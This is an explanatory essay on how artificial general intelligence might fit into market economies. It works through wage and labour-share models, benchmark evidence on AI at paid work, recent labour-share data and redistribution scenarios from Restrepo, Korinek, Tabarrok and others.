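# Could an AGI Operate Inside the Existing Economic System, and What Rules Would Follow?

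## What would it mean for an AGI to work inside the existing economic system?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most or all economically valuable work at least as well as people. The best-known definition comes from OpenAI's April 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) covered the charter as the company's new mission.

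Other definitions are based on intellectual ability. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024), for example, defines AGI as systems that perform intellectual tasks at or above the human level across domains, and separately assumes that capable robots will soon follow. OpenAI's definition is based on the labour market. A system meets it by outperforming people at the work employers and customers pay for. Because work is the main thing most people have to sell, such a system would compete with most of the population, which raises the question of how those people would then earn a living.

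OpenAI's charter addresses some of this. In it, the company pledges to use its influence over AGI for the benefit of all and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". The charter gives no mechanism for distributing those benefits, whether through wages, lower prices, dividends or public services. The company has since shifted its emphasis. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published in April 2026 say less about AGI and more about power.

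### What the present system relies on

Market economies run on property, contract, money, firms, courts, competition law and taxes. These institutions developed among people who work for a living, and they depend in several ways on people doing so.

Most adults live mainly on their own wages or those of someone in their household. Much of the welfare state depends on wage work too. Korinek points out that people typically qualify for a pension by working for decades and for unemployment benefit by losing a job, and that in many countries health cover comes with employment. High wages are historically recent. In his account, land was the scarce resource before industrialisation, and population grew until an extra worker produced barely enough to live on. Industrialisation made labour the scarce resource because machines multiplied faster than workers, and wages rose roughly in step with a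 twenty-fold increase in output in the advanced countries. An AGI that firms could copy at will would end or at least ease that scarcity.

Prices coordinate production without anyone drawing up a plan. When buyers want more of something than sellers offer, its price goes up and producers have a reason to make more. But buyers influence production only to the extent that they have money to spend. Wages therefore reward work and also give most people some influence over what the economy produces.

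Competition makes firms pass savings on to customers. A firm that cuts its costs but keeps its prices high will lose business to a rival, provided that rivals exist and newcomers can enter the market.

Contracts and courts require a party that can be held responsible. This party must be a legal person, which is a human or an organisation that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction, is not a legal person, so a person or company has to take legal responsibility for it. Some work must also by law be done by a human. Korinek's examples are the roles of politician, judge and company officer, and many medical and legal services.

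Governments raise much of their revenue from income tax on wages and social security contributions, and would need other sources if wages shrank.

### Income from work and income from ownership

Suppose that 10,000 people work on an island whose national income is $1,000 million a year. Wages come to $600 million, so the labour share, the fraction of national income paid for work, is 60%. The other 40%, the capital share, goes to the owners of capital, which means assets that produce income, such as machines, buildings and computer chips.

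The island's capital is worth $5,000 million, and nobody there will invest for less than 6% a year. Of the $400 million that owners receive, $300 million is the normal return, the minimum investors will accept. The remaining $100 million is rent, which in economics means anything earned above the normal return, for instance from a patent, a monopoly or an unusually good site. A tax on the normal return may discourage investment, but a tax only on rent should not, because the investors would have invested for less.

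Now let AGI arrive, in two versions.

| | Before AGI | AGI, wages rise | AGI, wages fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| National income ($ million) | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Capital ($ million) | 5,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Wages ($ million) | 600 | 900 | 300 |
| Normal return at 6% ($ million) | 300 | 1,200 | 600 |
| Rent ($ million) | 100 | 900 | 600 |
| Labour share | 60% | 30% | 20% |
| Average wage | $60,000 | $90,000 | $30,000 |

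In the case where income triples, the labour share halves but the average worker earns 50% more, so a falling labour share doesn't prove that workers are worse off. In the case where income grows by only half, wages drop to $30,000, and how the islanders fare depends on who owns the capital. If they own it equally, each receives another $120,000, for a total of $150,000, up from $100,000. If 1,000 of them own all of it, the same machines and output leave the other 9,000 with half their previous income, while each owner receives $1.2 million on top of a wage.

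### How economists framed the problem in 2024

Korinek wrote his paper in September 2024 for a conference of the Peterson Institute for International Economics and the International Monetary Fund. He took the arrival of AGI as given and set out eight challenges for economic policy:

1. Income distribution: the gains would go to those who own capital and control AGI, and support for everyone else could no longer depend on having worked.
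2. Education: many skills would lose their market value, though schooling would keep its value for citizenship.
3. Social and political stability: lost income and lost purpose could feed unrest, and concentrated wealth could weaken democracy.
4. Macroeconomic policy: demand might shift from household consumption to investment in AI, and unemployment would become a poor guide to inflation.
5. Competition: the cost of computing power, data and talent favours a few very large developers.
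6. Intellectual property: lawmakers would have to decide who owns what an AI invents, and for how long.
7. The environment: much faster growth could bring much greater energy use and emissions.
8. Global governance: a few countries and companies might hold most of the capability.

Nearly all of this assumes that markets keep working. Korinek rejects the idea, popular in Silicon Valley, that AGI would make prices and money obsolete. Land, energy and raw materials would still be limited, so people would still have to choose between uses for them. His main concern is who would have anything to spend. The list also omits AI agents that trade and sign contracts themselves. He discusses the law on who may hold a post chiefly as a barrier that protects some human jobs for a while.

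### Three claims that need separate tests

The argument that AGI could not simply be added to the existing economy contains three claims, and writers often run them together.

The coordination claim is that markets would stop organising production well. Prices might no longer direct resources towards what people want, a single developer might crowd out its competitors, or there might be nobody to hold responsible when an AI agent breaks a contract.

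The distribution claim is that production would go well, perhaps spectacularly, but the gains would not reach most people, as in the example of the island with 1,000 owners. This could happen even if markets work properly, because an efficient economy can still leave most of its members poor.

The power claim is that people would lose the means to correct either failure. Workers can strike, and a government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to want a healthy and educated workforce. If employers and governments no longer needed people's work or the taxes on their wages, voters would have less to bargain with.

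The seriousness of the distribution claim depends heavily on the power claim. Korinek observes that giving a small share of the extra output to the workers whose wages had fallen could leave everybody better off than before, but he adds that politics might prevent this. The island's problem is one of tax and ownership law, difficult but familiar, as long as people keep their political power. Without that power, the necessary law may never pass, or may not last.

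### The case that existing institutions would cope

On the opposing view, AGI is one more kind of capital. Somebody buys a data centre, insures it and pays tax on it, as somebody once did with a power loom. Machines have been displacing workers for more than two centuries, while wages in the industrial countries have risen enormously. Institutions also changed during that time. Germany introduced compulsory sickness insurance in 1883 and the United States passed its first federal antitrust law in 1890, and both countries remained market economies. Higher taxes on capital, tougher competition authorities and new liability rules for AI agents would be the same kind of reform.

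Economic models allow for this. In Korinek and Donghyun Suh's business-as-usual scenario, some tasks always remain human, either because only people can do them or because people choose not to automate them. Output grows by about 2% a year, and wages and the returns to capital rise roughly together, even though automation never stops. But wages can fall, even if some tasks stay human forever, if automation outpaces the build-up of capital that makes the remaining human work more productive.

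A second argument comes from comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. Korinek cites Noah Smith, an economics writer, for the view that people would therefore always find gainful work alongside machines. Korinek replies that the principle establishes that there is a gain from trade, but not how large it is. Horses still have a comparative advantage over engines in some sense, but the combustion engine destroyed most of their economic value. Wages could therefore fall a long way, although this argument doesn't establish that they will.

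The history of industrialisation is better evidence about whether institutions can adapt to AGI than about what would happen to wages. Every earlier machine needed people to operate it, repair it and do the jobs it could not, but an AGI in the full sense would do those jobs as well. Legislatures did adapt to industrialisation, and that is still a reason to think they could adapt again, as long as the power claim is false.

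### How close current systems are

The most direct measure of AI at paid work is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced in October 2025. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis, and the median project takes a professional 11.5 hours, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Human reviewers compare the AI's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects at launch, and the best score had reached 16.1% by July 2026. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%.

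Some of the earlier rise came from a better setup around the model. In the July tests, a second AI agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent faulty work back, and the top model could spend up to $150 per project. An employer could buy the same setup, so the gain is economically real. The projects were worth about $600 each on average, which suggests that quality limits AI more than cost does.

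METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a different measure, the 50% time horizon, introduced by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025). It is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By METR's figures of November 2026, public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, while a plausible error in the human timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

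AI models do less well on work without checkable answers. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Still, METR's ratings of newer models on such tasks have moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it within a year. The research organisation Epoch AI tried models on its staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October the leading models scored 65% on average, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). A month later Hong tested six models and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). These results are more relevant to the charter's definition than the time horizons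 are, because an employer who replaces a worker needs the whole job done, including the parts that nobody has written down.

Forecasters disagree about how long the gap will last. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It relies on METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace, largely because AI now helps with the research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) predicts slower progress. It compares the length of tasks AI can complete, as extrapolated from benchmark scores, with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 and 41 times too long. Automated AI researchers would not by themselves meet OpenAI's definition of AGI,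 since most paid work lies outside AI research, but they could speed up the development of a system that does.

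## What happens to wages when machines can do any job?

Once AI can do any job, an employer can compare a person's wage with the price of the compute (computing capacity) needed to do the same work. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025), a Yale economist and member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, models an economy where every employer makes this comparison. In the model, people still earn wages, but those wages stop rising with the economy, and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

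### How the model works

Restrepo divides the economy into types of work, such as producing energy or treating patients. For each type, the amount of work done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is human labour, Q is the compute that firms devote to that work, and α is the compute it takes to replace one unit of human work. If α is 50, then 100 units of compute do as much as two people. Today α is infinite for many types of work, because no amount of compute will do them.

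The model assumes that AGI arrives, meaning that α becomes finite for every type of work, and that total compute is limited at any moment but grows without bound.

The same rule applies to physical and social work. For physical work, Restrepo counts a machine's energy use along with its compute. For social work, he argues that enough compute can make up for the missing human touch, and he doubts that parents would refuse a far better diagnosis for a sick child because a machine made it. His model therefore treats a preference for human care as a high but finite α.

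He separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing unless the amount of that work grows too, or its value rises without limit. His examples include energy, food, shelter, logistics, science and national security. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount and a moderate price while everything else expands. He suggests this includes arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support, the work of judges and perhaps academic economics.

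Machines eventually do every type of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it too. If a type of bottleneck work were left to people alone, the amount of it would stay the same while growing compute expanded everything else, so its price would rise. Because α is finite, that price would eventually exceed the cost of doing the work with compute, and firms would automate it. The price of supplementary work may never rise that far, so some of it may be left to people alone.

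Fortune (2026) reported that, according to Restrepo, most human work will not be automated. In his chapter, he more cautiously calls this an "intriguing possibility". It would happen only if most of today's work turned out to be supplementary, which depends on what people want in the future.

### An example with two tasks

Suppose 100 people make a product that requires two tasks. Output is 2 × √(X₁ × X₂), where X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of work done on each task, so a shortage of either limits output. If machines can do a task, one unit of compute replaces one person (α = 1). Markets are competitive, so each worker earns what one more worker would add to output.

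| | Compute | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do both tasks | 0 | 100 | 1 | 100% |
| Machines can do one task | 10,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 50% |
| Machines can do one task | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 100 | 50% |
| Machines can do both tasks | 10,000 | 10,100 | 1 | 1% |
| Machines can do both tasks | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | 1 | 0.01% |

While machines can do only one of two tasks, the people doing the other are scarce, and every increase in compute makes them more valuable. This is roughly how industrialisation raised wages. Once machines can also do the second task, owners move compute to it, because with 10,000 units of compute, an extra unit adds 10 to output there but only 0.1 in the first task. They keep moving it until an extra unit adds the same amount in both. Output then equals compute plus people, or 10,000 + 100.

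The same holds for any number of tasks, as long as doubling people and compute together doubles output. When machines do some of every type of work, Restrepo's formula for output is

Y = A × (compute + compute-equivalent of human skill)

where A is what one unit of compute adds to output. The compute-equivalent of a worker's skill is the α of the hardest work to automate that the worker can do, and the wage is A times that figure. People who keep some supplementary work to themselves earn less than this, because at the full amount a firm would automate them.

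Wages stay positive because compute always has another use, and a person who does a job frees compute for that use. But wages stop growing with output because machines can do every job without people, so adding compute raises output without making workers more productive.

Wages could also rise in an extended version of the model, in which AI does scientific research and the resulting technology makes both people and machines more productive. If compute grew by 20% a year and technology improved by 10%, output would grow by about 30% and wages by about 10%. The labour share would still fall towards zero, even as workers got richer.

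### How small the labour share could become

Restrepo shows that labour's share of income cannot exceed the human share of all computing, where each person counts as the compute it would take to replace them. If that is 10¹⁶ operations per second, which is within his range of estimates for the human brain, 8 billion people count as 8 × 10²⁵. When machines reach 10²⁷ operations per second, labour's share can be at most 8 × 10²⁵ divided by 1.08 × 10²⁷, or about 7%.

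The result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power. Restrepo gives a range of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ in one place and 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ in another. The right figure could also be well below the brain's, since much of what a brain computes has nothing to do with a person's job. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a short note on the chapter, estimates that a model like GPT-4 requires 10¹¹ to 10¹³ for reasoning tasks.

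| Operations per second to replace one person | All 8 billion people | Highest labour share with machines at 10²⁷ | Machine compute at which the ceiling is 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 8 × 10²² | 0.008% | 10²⁴ |
| 10¹⁵ | 8 × 10²⁴ | 0.8% | 10²⁶ |
| 10¹⁶ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 7% | 10²⁷ |
| 10¹⁷ | 8 × 10²⁶ | 44% | 10²⁸ |
| 10¹⁸ | 8 × 10²⁷ | 89% | 10²⁹ |

The same note estimates the world's AI compute at about 10²² in 2025. Restrepo's figures imply that total computing has grown roughly tenfold every six years since 2007. At that pace, AI compute would take 30 years to grow from 10²² to 10²⁷. If it grew tenfold every two years, it would take ten. The ceiling also applies only once machines can do all the bottleneck work. Before then, people could still earn far more than their compute-equivalent.

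Physical work might be the last to be automated. The note argues that if physical bottleneck tasks need vastly more compute than cognitive ones, people could keep doing them for a long time, which would keep the labour share above zero. They could do so indefinitely only if some tasks were impossible to automate or compute stopped growing. Each condition contradicts one of Restrepo's two assumptions, so the possibility of permanent human work is more a reason to doubt that AGI in the full sense will arrive than a flaw in his reasoning.

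### Comparative advantage

The appeal to comparative advantage, a principle David Ricardo set out in the early nineteenth century, rests on opportunity cost. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, describe the argument with a common metaphor in which people are to AGI as ants are to people. Even if an AGI were that much more capable, it could not use the same compute for two jobs at once, so it could gain by leaving some jobs to people.

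Restrepo agrees that opportunity cost keeps wages above zero, but disagrees that AI and people would divide the work between them. In Ricardo's example, with two countries and two goods, only one country has to specialise. If the other is large enough, it makes both goods and its costs set their relative price. Restrepo's slides illustrate this with bread and wine. If AI made only bread and people made only wine, bread would pile up while the supply of wine stayed fixed, and it would soon be profitable to have AI make wine as well.

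So people do the work in which they have a comparative advantage, and their wage is the cost of the compute that could do it instead. Suppose someone can do one job that would take 5 units of compute and another that would take 50. They do the second and earn what 50 units would cost. If 50 units rent for $3 an hour, the wage is $3 an hour.

Much therefore depends on the price of compute. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that this price will fall towards zero, and that pay will fall with it in any job whose results can be measured. It argues that pay rises with productivity only where results are hard to measure, and that workers lose this premium once somebody finds a way to measure them. In Restrepo's model, the price of compute settles above zero because there are always uses for more compute. Recent prices fit his model better. In a June 2026 interview with Alex Imas and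 Philip Trammell, two economists who study AGI, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted that an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, although the world had far more compute. Three years is a short record, though, and demand could still fall behind supply.

### Scarce materials and slower chips

The National Bureau of Economic Research, which published Restrepo's chapter, also issued a formal response to it. In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) accept much of the framework but question several assumptions.

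One assumption is constant returns to scale, which means that doubling people and compute doubles output. This fails if production also needs something that people and compute can't supply, such as rare earth minerals. Each extra unit of compute then adds less than the one before, so A falls, and wages fall with it. If 10% of income went to scarce materials, a thousandfold increase in compute would roughly halve the wage.

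In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) added a fixed resource of that size to their business-as-usual scenario. With this limit, wages peak after about ten years instead of rising for ever, and after 25 years people are no longer scarcer than machines.

Restrepo answers that AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it did not, he argues, total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. But wages could fall even as that total rose, which would leave a worker who owns no land worse off.

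Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute will keep growing as Restrepo assumes. Microprocessors improved by 52% a year in 1994–2003 but by only 4% a year in 2015–2018. Graphics chips, which run most AI, have done better but face the same physical limits. Better algorithms have made up much of the difference. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. But algorithms have theoretical limits too, and automation has to be affordable as well as technically possible. They cite an estimate that for some computer vision tasks machines can already do, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

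Their example of a skill that barely improves with more compute, ARC-AGI-2, no longer holds. On this test of applying unfamiliar rules, the best AI had scored 16% when they wrote, against a human average of 62%. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). One benchmark is not enough to tell whether chips will keep improving, but a slowdown in chips would mostly postpone Restrepo's results. Growth in compute would have to stop to overturn them.

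### What could happen to wages along the way

Restrepo proves that total wages under AGI would be at least as high as in an economy with no automation. Thompson and colleagues reply that today's economy is already partly automated, and that today's wages reflect the scarcity of people for the jobs that remain. In the two-task example, workers earn 1 with no machines, 10 when machines do one task, and 1 again when machines do both. Automating the second task cuts wages by 90%, even though they never fall below the level with no machines, consistent with Restrepo's result.

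Korinek and Suh's model gives a rough idea of how large such a fall might be. It ranks tasks by how complex they are for a machine, and machines take over the simplest tasks first. Wages depend on whether automation outpaces investment. Of the model's four scenarios, business as usual is the mildest.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Path of wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise by about 2% a year |
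| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the last task goes |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, then slow progress | Collapse early, recover from about year 9 |

Wages collapse before machines can do everything because the remaining human tasks need fewer people than are available. The other workers have to take work that machines also do, for what a machine would earn, and competition brings everyone's pay down to that level. With the model's parameter values, the wage drops from about 1.4 to 0.5, a loss of nearly two thirds. A worker with no machines would also earn 0.5, so the minimum pay guaranteed by Restrepo's result could be far below what people earn now. These figures are calculated with general technology held constant. Korinek and Suh find that automating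 research would raise wages along with all other incomes.

Faster automation can raise wage growth, but only up to a point. On the same parameter values, long-run wage growth is highest when machines take over 9% of the remaining human tasks each year. Beyond that pace wage growth slows, and above 18% a year wages collapse because investment cannot keep up. The parameters are illustrative, so the exact percentages mean little, but the results show that the speed of automation can matter as much as its extent.

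Restrepo reaches a similar conclusion about speed. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually as they can afford more of it, and total wages rise throughout, although pay in some trades may fall for a while. If automation is instead limited by a lack of algorithms, firms adopt each advance as soon as it appears. Some workers then suddenly lose a large part of their income, while workers whose jobs machines cannot yet do earn a large premium for a time. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture, with a lack of compute delaying the automation of some tasks and a lack of algorithms delaying others.

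Even slow automation can hurt the workers it displaces. In the interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Imas gave the example of American telephone operators, whose work companies automated over about 20 years starting in 1920. The operators found other jobs, but at lower pay.

### Services that people want from a person

All this assumes that, with enough compute, a machine can replace any worker. Thompson and colleagues doubt that machines can replace athletes, because much of what spectators value in sport is that humans are competing. Korinek lists similar cases, including childcare, therapy, religious ministry and the performing arts. If people want more of these services as they grow richer, this work could become a bottleneck that no amount of compute can remove.

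Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, makes the fullest case for this. He expects spending and jobs to move into what he calls the relational sector, where the person providing a service is part of what the customer is paying for. He compares this shift to the decline of farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. As food became cheap and people became richer, they spent the difference on other things. Imas cites research that attributes more than three quarters of such shifts to rising incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices.

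He also has evidence from an experiment with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for art prints, some made by humans and some with AI. Bids for human-made prints were 44% higher when the print was the only copy than when there were many. For AI-made prints the increase was only 21%, apparently because people assume a machine can always make another.

The sectors Imas has in mind, including education, care and hospitality, already provide nearly 50 million American jobs. He predicts that labour will remain a substantial part of the economy, but not that the labour share will rise or even hold steady.

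In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026), Philip Trammell shows how even a mild taste for human services could have a large effect on labour's share of spending. In his example, machine-made goods can give a person at most 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most 1. Suppose each person has one unit of human services. With 2 units of machine-made goods per person, labour receives 12% of spending. With 5 units it receives 52%, and with 10 units 99%, because people then have nearly all the goods they could want and value more goods very little compared with human services.

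Trammell nevertheless thinks the labour share will probably fall towards zero, because the example assumes a fixed range of goods. He imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 who predicts that people will eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and spend the rest of their income on singers. A thousand years later people are vastly richer, but they spend the money on cars and smartphones, and almost none of it goes to singers. An AGI could invent new products much faster than people have. Human services also take up the customer's time, and people give up more by spending an hour at a concert as machine-made entertainment improves.

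Another difficulty, suggested by Restrepo's slides, is that even if everyone came to value some form of art without limit, it would support growing wages for only a select few. This objection is weaker for nursing and teaching, which need many workers, than for sport and music.

The evidence so far does not settle whether Imas or Trammell is right. Rich households do spend a larger part of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services, as Imas says. But in the United States the labour share has fallen while the country has grown richer, and Joachim Hubmer, an economist whom both of them cite, attributes the fall to technology creating more uses for capital. Art auctions show what people will pay for a human touch today, but not whether they would choose it over products that nobody has invented yet. Imas himself told Patel that economists lack the data they need on what people would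 buy at different prices.

Governments could also reserve some work for humans by law. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. With enough of them, wages could keep growing even after machines could do everything. Slowing automation would have a similar effect, but the economy would lose a growing share of its potential output.

### What the data show so far

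Labour's share of American income is falling. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The share was 53.0% in 2021, 51.7% in 2022 and 50.9% in 2025, according to the official series behind that figure, the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income*. If the rest of 2026 is similar, it will be the first year below half since 1929, when the share was 49.5%. The two years are not really comparable, because many more Americans worked for themselves in 1929, on farms and in shops, and the series does not count their earnings as employee pay.

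The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a separate measure that includes an estimate for the self-employed. It was 63.9% in early 2000. By the second quarter of 2026 it had fallen to 52.8%, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026).

AI cannot explain most of this decline. It began well before language models were useful at work, and more than a third of the fall since 2021 came in 2022, before ChatGPT's release at the end of that year could have had much effect. *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, as saying that recent productivity gains also predate AI. The latest drop is steeper, at 1.3 percentage points between the 2025 average and the third quarter of 2026. It coincided with a surge in company profits, which rose by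 9% in the second quarter alone. AI may be contributing to those profits, but the national accounts do not separate its effect from others.

There is little sign of mass unemployment. In the interview with Patel, Imas said employment among Americans of prime working age was at its highest level apart from the peak around 2000. Workers are receiving a smaller share of income even though employment is near its peak.

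Two studies of the occupations most exposed to AI reached different results. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), used American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found no effect on earnings or hours, with enough precision to rule out average changes above 1%. Both findings may be right, because a loss confined to new recruits could be too small to show up in an average.

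Both studies cover a period when AI could complete tasks of about an hour at most, not the day-long tasks it can manage now. Korinek and Suh's model also predicts strong employment at this stage, whichever scenario is right. In their baseline AGI scenario, wages rise for some time before they collapse, so good figures in 2026 do not rule that scenario out.

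## Who would receive the gains?

Total labour income is output multiplied by labour's share, so the islanders in the earlier example could earn more even though that share halved. In *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, a September 2026 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Alex Tabarrok worked out how far the share could fall before workers earned less.

He assumes that without AI, output per person would grow by 2% a year and labour would go on receiving 60% of it. If AI raises growth to 5% a year, the economy after ten years is larger than it would have been without AI by a factor of

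(1.05 ÷ 1.02)¹⁰ ≈ 1.34

If the economy grows by 34%, labour's share of income can fall from 60% to about 45% (60 ÷ 1.34) without reducing total labour income. With growth of 10% a year, the economy more than doubles, and the share can fall to 28%.

If the share falls further, the government has to transfer the difference to workers to keep their total income where it would have been. Tabarrok calculates the transfer for three views of AI.

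| View of AI | Growth a year | Labour share after ten years | Share at which workers break even | Transfer needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaces few workers, adds little output | 2.1% | 56.6% | 59% | 2.7% of GDP |
| Also creates new work for people | 4.1% | 51.4% | 49% | None |
| Displaces three quarters of labour income | 10% | 22.9% | 28% | 5.3% of GDP |

The third case looks the worst for workers, but compensating them would be much easier than in the first. The owners of capital would have to give up about 9% of their gains from AI in the third case, compared with almost three quarters in the first, because there the economy has hardly grown and most of their gains have come from lower wages.

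The speed at which workers' share of income falls matters as much as the size of the fall. With 10% growth, workers' total income keeps up with what it would have been without AI as long as their share shrinks by no more than about 7% a year. If the share instead halves every five years, it falls from 60% to 15% in ten years. The economy is then 2.6 times its original size, but workers receive about a third less than they did at the start.

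Compensation would still become more affordable over time. If labour's share fell to zero and growth stayed at 10%, giving workers the income they would have had without AI would take 28% of GDP after ten years, 13% after twenty and 6% after thirty. But this is a low standard, because it leaves the whole gain from AI with the owners.

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models the United States up to 2030. It separates cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62% of workers, from all others. In the model, AI affects only cognitive work. The two kinds of work complement each other, so when AI makes cognitive work cheap, electricians and builders become relatively scarce and their pay rises.

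The three scenarios differ in how capable AI becomes, how widely people use it, and how often it replaces workers instead of helping them. The economists do not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of all tasks within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Use of AI on those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use it | 35% | 57% | 120% |
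| AI work done without a human | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labour income, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income, compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
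| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The extreme scenario fits Tabarrok's arithmetic almost exactly. Labour receives 45% of an economy 1.32 times as large, and 0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.60, so workers as a group earn about what they would have earned anyway. Almost all of the extra output goes to the owners of capital.

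That balance depends partly on an assumption about how readily investors supply more capital. In the main results, a 1% rise in the rent that capital earns leads them to supply about 3% more. Korinek and colleagues also ran the extreme scenario with other values for this response. The last column is the product of their figures for GDP and the labour share.

| Extra capital for a 1% rise in its rent | GDP | Labour share | Average wage | Total labour income |
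|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +21.3% | 41.2% | −9.2% | −17% |
| 3% (main results) | +32.4% | 45.2% | +9.7% | about 0 |
| 6% | +37.2% | 46.9% | +18.3% | +7% |
| Unlimited | +43.3% | 49.1% | +30.1% | +17% |

When capital is slow to expand, its owners can charge more for it, and workers have fewer machines to make them productive. The economists acknowledge that 3% is more than five years of saving would produce at historical rates. They chose it because much of the new capital is compute, which investors around the world finance and builders can build in a year or two. A long shortage of chips or electricity would move the result towards the first row, where workers lose a sixth of their income during a boom.

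### Which workers lose, and how quickly

The extreme scenario also shifts a large amount of income between workers, which the total does not show. Workers in cognitive occupations, as a group, earn 31% less than they would without AI, and everyone else gains nearly the same amount. Keeping the cognitive group's income at its no-AI level would take about 9% of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined.

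Almost all of this happens after 2027, so an accountant or office manager would have two or three years to adjust. The loss could come as lower pay or lost jobs, depending on how fast wages adjust. If they adjust freely, pay for cognitive work ends up 42% below what it would have been without AI, and few people are out of work. If they barely adjust, pay holds up but 24% of cognitive workers are unemployed.

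The real losses could be larger. In the model, an office worker who becomes an electrician earns an electrician's full wage from the first day. In practice, displaced workers who find new jobs typically earn 10% to 20% less than before, according to research that Korinek and colleagues cite. The model also leaves out the drop in consumer spending that mass unemployment would normally cause.

Above all, it leaves out advances in robotics, which is largely why the economists stop at 2030. As in the two-task example, the 34% rise in wages for other work would last only until machines could do that work too. The extreme scenario therefore describes a stage on the way to AGI, and a comparatively good one for manual workers.

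Compensating workers could be harder if AI is less capable, as in Tabarrok's first case. Korinek and colleagues combine the substantial scenario's technology with the extreme scenario's rate of job replacement and a slow supply of capital. GDP then rises by 7.2%, but protecting the incomes of cognitive workers would use up 84% of the gain.

They doubt that compensation on the scale of 9% of GDP would happen on its own. No government has ever paid so much in response to a new technology, and most American workers who lost their jobs to Chinese imports received no such help.

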